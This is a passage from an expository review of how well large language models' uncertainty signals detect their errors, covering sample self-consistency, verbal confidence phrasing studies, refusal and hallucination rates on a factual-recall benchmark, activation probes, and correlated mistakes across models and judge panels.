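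The different prompts seem the more likely explanation. With one prompt and fixed settings, the software draws every sample from practically the same distribution, so the model's fixed preferences should explain nearly all of the answer frequencies, but they might not when the prompts vary. If one participant's wording led the model to answer 12 in 80% of samples and another's led it to answer 15 in 80%, the combined answers would be split much more evenly than those in either batch.

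Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation that let preferences vary between batches. On AIME, it produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement. Such variation could therefore explain the gap, but the simulation overestimated agreement by too much to describe the data well.

Even a nearly unanimous answer can change from one batch of samples to another. Using the same data, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of GPT-4.1 mini batches on the same GPQA questions. The most common answer differed in 40% of the comparisons, and in 17% of those where at least 98% of the samples agreed.

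The simulations can't show where a preference comes from. It might come from a misconception in the training data, from post-training, or from a tendency to favour certain option positions, which Ding's shuffling test suggested. A lower temperature also makes the favourite answer more frequent in both the real and the simulated batches.

### Which causes make agreement informative

Agreement among samples is evidence of correctness only if samples agree more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right on half of a set of questions, and all ten samples match on 70% of the questions it gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong. A unanimous answer is then right 87.5% of the time. If a lower temperature or further training raises those rates of unanimity to 95% and 70% without changing any majority answer, a unanimous answer is right only 58% of the time.

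Knowledge makes agreement informative because it mostly raises the share for right answers, while a steady preference for a wrong answer raises the share for wrong ones. A low temperature raises both shares, but a user can often undo that by raising the temperature. Post-training can make agreement more or less informative. When it moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, as the rise in accuracy from 40% to 63% on HotPotQA suggests, more of the unanimous answers will be right. When it only strengthens the answer that was already most likely, agreement becomes less informative, and the user can't easily reverse the change.

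A user can test for some of these causes without knowing the right answers. If agreement falls sharply at a higher temperature, it depended on the temperature setting, and if the majority answer changes when the options are reordered, that answer depended on their order. But a model can keep giving the same answer under both changes whether that answer is a well-supported fact or a widespread misconception, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the samples.

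## Whether other signals show the uncertainty that samples miss

When all of a model's samples agree, the agreement rate is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on these answers is exactly 0.5. Another signal helps here only if it ranks the right answers above the wrong ones.

Few studies test this directly. Tan and colleagues came close, because every wrong answer in one of their test sets was a self-consistent error. But they didn't require the right answers to be equally stable. A score that mostly reflects stability will rank some unstable right answers below stable wrong ones, so the AUROCs they report for such scores are probably lower than they would be among stable answers alone.

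### Asking the model how sure it is

In that test, asking a model whether its answer was true was moderately useful at best. A model could judge its answers badly because it has no information about its mistakes, or because it has some but expresses it poorly.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, studied only how models express uncertainty, by giving them the uncertainty to describe. They created 100 probability distributions, each representing an imaginary forecast of an event such as a flood, and drew 100 numbers from each. The prompt listed these numbers, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The model then chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

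The distributions combined ten values of the most likely probability, $m$, with ten values of a concentration, $k$. A higher $k$ means the numbers are closer together and the uncertainty is lower. Nine models described every distribution ten times at each of ten temperatures, in six settings that included cancer prediction and gambling.

The study's calibration score depends on order. Take two distributions that got different likelihood phrases. The pair earns 1 point if the distribution with the stronger phrase has the higher $m$, half a point if the two values of $m$ are equal, and nothing otherwise. With $J$ for the total points, $J_{\max}$ for the number of pairs and $g$ for the number of different phrases the model used, the score is

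$$\frac{J}{J_{\max}} \times \frac{\log g}{\log 7}$$

The score for uncertainty works the same way, with $k$ in place of $m$. Despite its name, this score is closer to discrimination than to calibration, since a model that called a 30% chance "very likely" and a 40% chance "virtually certain" would still rank the two chances correctly. The second factor penalizes a narrow vocabulary, so a model that used only two phrases would score 0.36 even if it ordered them perfectly.

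The table shows six of the nine models. Consistency is the share of pairs of repeats with the same phrase.

| Model | Consistency, likelihood | Calibration score, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty | Calibration score, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
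| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4's phrases were perfectly consistent in both tasks, but only its likelihood phrases followed the numbers well. Across all nine models, the correlation between consistency and calibration score for likelihood was only about 0.15. Higher temperatures made most models less consistent but slightly raised their calibration scores. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attribute this rise partly to a wider choice of phrases.

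The models mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" to describe uncertainty, regardless of the spread of the numbers. The researchers suggest that models tend towards noncommittal language, and that the people who wrote the training text also describe uncertainty poorly. They acknowledge that some of the caution may be appropriate.

The test itself explains part of the gap. All 100 distributions are fairly narrow, with standard deviations between about 0.7 and 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" doesn't really fit any of them, but a model that never uses the phrase loses marks. The test also scores by $k$ alone, although the spread depends on $m$ as well. A distribution with $m$ = 0.05 and $k$ = 150 has almost the same standard deviation as one with $m$ = 0.45 and $k$ = 650 (about 1.9 points), but the second is scored as much more certain. When the researchers scored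 by variance instead, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B from 0.33 to 0.54, both still well below GPT-5.4's 0.96 for likelihood.

Models might also have struggled to work out the spread from a list of 100 numbers. To test this, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues put the exact $m$ and $k$ in the prompt, but no model improved on either task. They conclude that models have trouble putting a known number into words. This seems plausible, because people have conventions for describing a probability of 0.35 but not a concentration of 350. GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases were within 0.08, on average, of the probabilities that published expert scales assign to them.

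None of this tests whether a model can detect its own errors, because the prompt supplied the uncertainty. When a model answers a trivia question, the uncertainty has to come from somewhere else. The tweet-labelling study by Reiter and colleagues is more relevant to that case. It found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether the model would repeat its label better than it predicted whether the label would match people's.

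Token probabilities, where a provider makes them available, can avoid some of the wording problem. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model assessing a patient that assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". When the prompt is reworded, these change to 0.20 and 0.40. Greedy decoding would give a different phrase for each prompt and repeat it every time, but the total for urgent care is 0.60 in both cases. Dixon adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, then uses cases with known probabilities to convert the totals into calibrated ones. In tests on two models, where the prompt again contained the evidence, probabilities derived from phrases did better than the confidence figures the models wrote when asked.

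### Declining to answer

A model can also express uncertainty in the answer itself, by outputting "I don't know." Ten runs that all give this answer are perfectly self-consistent and still express uncertainty, even at a temperature of zero.

Dropping refusals from repeated samples can hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose six of ten runs produce the same answer and four produce refusals. The agreement rate is 1 if the software discards the refusals as invalid, but 0.6 if it counts them.

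AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. In the firm's results from late October 2026, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% in November. These figures aren't comparable with older ones because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October to remove public questions and those that had become too easy.

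The test also has an overall index, which Artificial Analysis describes as rewarding right answers, penalizing wrong ones and leaving refusals unpenalized. It works out as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Combining the index with the published accuracy or hallucination rate gives approximate results for three models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
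| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Fable answered the most questions correctly, but Carbon's answers were more likely to be right. Carbon's refusals therefore prevented most of its potential errors, but they also left more than a third of the questions unanswered.

The rates are only indirect evidence about stable errors because they don't show how many of the wrong answers would recur in every run. A refusal is also a yes-or-no signal, so it can't separate right from wrong answers among the questions a model does answer.

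### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, in this case whether an answer is right. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ holds the activations at the last token of the answer, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned from labelled answers, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged, and using it requires no extra samples.

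*The Confidence Manifold* covered 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that probes were far better than semantic entropy at spotting TruthfulQA's misconceptions. None of the test questions appeared in the probes' training data.

A simple method detected the signal about as well as a trained probe. The researchers reduced the activations to between two and eight dimensions, averaged those for right and wrong answers separately, and checked which average a new answer was closer to. The direction associated with right answers also influenced one model's answers. Pushing the model's activations in that direction lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%, while random directions had almost no effect.

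The internal signal's advantage over other signals was mostly limited to misconceptions. On three standard question sets, asking the same Qwen model whether an answer was true gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the internal signal's 0.91 to 0.97. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred badly to those three sets, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several data sets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. Using a probe on a new kind of question therefore requires training it on varied labelled examples and testing it on that kind of question.

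Another limitation is that the researchers supplied the answers. A probe may recognise "Sydney" as a wrong answer for Australia's capital in a model that would have answered "Canberra". Wrong answers that the model itself generates repeatedly are harder to detect.

Tan and colleagues tested that case by training probes on a model's activations for its own answers. On self-consistent errors, the probes' AUROCs fell from 0.75–0.86 to 0.69–0.79 when the training and test questions came from different data sets.

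An AUROC in this range can be useful. Suppose a model's samples all agree on each of 1,000 questions, the agreed answer is right on 800 of them, and a probe has an AUROC of 0.85. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 20% of the right answers also flags about 73% of the wrong ones. A person would have to check 307 answers, and the error rate among the other 693 would be about 8%, compared with 20% across all 1,000.

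### A second model reads the answer

Tan and colleagues improved their probes by adding a second language model. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe predicts from its activations whether the answer is right. The final error score is

$$(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

where $s_{\text{own}}$ and $s_{\text{second}}$ are the error scores from the two probes. The researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ on separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, the second model raised the AUROCs to 0.81–0.93 within a data set and 0.79–0.88 across data sets.

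They also compared several second models for Qwen2.5 7B on science questions. The probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Second model's probe alone | Both probes | Weight on second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

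With a 70-billion-parameter model, the first model's activations contributed little or nothing. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions correctly. If so, it is a good checker, but the result isn't evidence of hidden uncertainty in the first model. The two small models are more interesting because they could probably answer fewer questions correctly than Qwen2.5 7B but still added some information.

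This method needs the second model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. A user can more easily ask another model the same question and compare the answers.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Published figures on how often models share mistakes seem to conflict. In Tan and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 87% for 15 models.

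The studies differ mainly in their denominators. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right. The other two studies counted only cases in which more than one model was wrong. An error counted toward the 9.6% only if Llama was also wrong, chose the same wrong answer and repeated it in every sample. If the chances of these three conditions were 40%, 60% and 40%, the result would be 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6%. So the low figure is compatible with two models choosing the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong.

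The number of possible answers matters too. Tan and colleagues used free-text questions, which allow countless different mistakes. The leaderboard with the 60% figure has four options per question, so two models choosing wrong options at random would match a third of the time. Kim and colleagues also studied a leaderboard on which most questions have ten options. There the models matched 42% of the time, and random choices would match 12.7% of the time. Correcting for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa gives

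$$\frac{0.60-0.333}{1-0.333} = 0.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.423-0.127}{1-0.127} = 0.34$$

The two leaderboards are therefore closer than 60% and 42% suggest.

The Colombian questions also had four options, but Manrique and colleagues give no formula for the 87%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is high partly because of how it is calculated. That share is always 100% when only one model fails, and averages 67% when two fail and choose wrong options at random. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, for example because they referred to a document the models didn't have.

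Models' agreement on wrong answers varies widely between questions, which an average doesn't show. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. The share of models choosing the most common wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly the level expected by chance, to 100%.

More accurate models share more of their mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression for the four-option leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both miss. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance. Wrong answer keys could account for some of the trend, since two strong models that both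 give the true answer to a miskeyed question will appear to share an error. They could also explain why GPT-4.1 and the Claude models in Ding's comparison all missed the same six questions.

For someone checking a stable answer, the most useful figure is the share of the first model's mistakes that the second model repeats. Suppose 80% of the first model's unanimous answers are right and the second model agrees with 90% of those. If the second model is also wrong on 40% of the first model's errors, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 24% of the errors. An answer that both models give is then right 94% of the time. If the second model is instead wrong on 80% of the errors and gives the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases, it repeats about 70% of them, and agreement raises the chance of a right answer only from 80% to 84%.

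### When agreement between models helps

Manrique and colleagues found that majority voting across 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They conclude that voting doesn't help, but it would clearly help anyone who didn't already know which model was best. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which they take as a sign of knowledge that voting fails to recover. However, with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would reach 98.7% on the same measure.

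Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes a stronger case for consensus. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved a problem once. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.47, compared with 0.68 for repeated samples from one model. In another test, every method chose from the same 12 candidate answers by Qwen3-235B. On olympiad maths, choosing by agreement between the models was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a vote over Qwen's own samples. On GPQA, the figures were 35.9% and 33.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

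All four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 questions, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. The published rates imply that the models agreed on about 26 GPQA questions and got six of them wrong. Overall accuracy on GPQA also looks low for these models, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

Liu gives a formula for how often all the models agree on a wrong answer. Let $M$ be the number of models, $a$ their average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, and $s$ the chance that a model which is wrong gives the most attractive wrong answer. With $k = 1/\rho - 1$,

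$$\text{shared-error rate} = s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}$$

The product is the chance that every model is wrong, and $s^M$ is the chance that they then all make the same mistake. Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.8% of questions. With a correlation of 0.47, they are all wrong on 11%. If $s$ is 0.6, they all give the same wrong answer on about 1.5% of questions, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent. Across seven sets of questions, the formula's predictions were within one percentage point of the observed rates on average.

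Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure the same problem in judge models that choose the better of two responses. They calculate how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information as $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The ten open-weight judges had an error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each is wrong on 8% of comparisons, then when one is wrong, a given other judge is also wrong about 60% of the time. Because there are only two responses to choose from, both judges then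 pick the same wrong one.

As a rough estimate, applying the formula to Liu's correlations makes twelve samples from one model equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The effective number can't exceed 1/0.68, or about 1.5, however many samples are drawn. Four different models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, a modest advantage. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. When they added five weaker judges to six stronger ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than that of the six alone (90.0%) but less often than that of the three strongest judges (93.3%).

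Liu found that a vote across different models was more often right than one model's agreement with itself, but that self-agreement could be the better calibrated score when accuracy was held equal. On the GPQA questions that the whole panel got wrong, Liu found that the models had followed the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit. A fifth model that had learned the same convention would probably have agreed with them.
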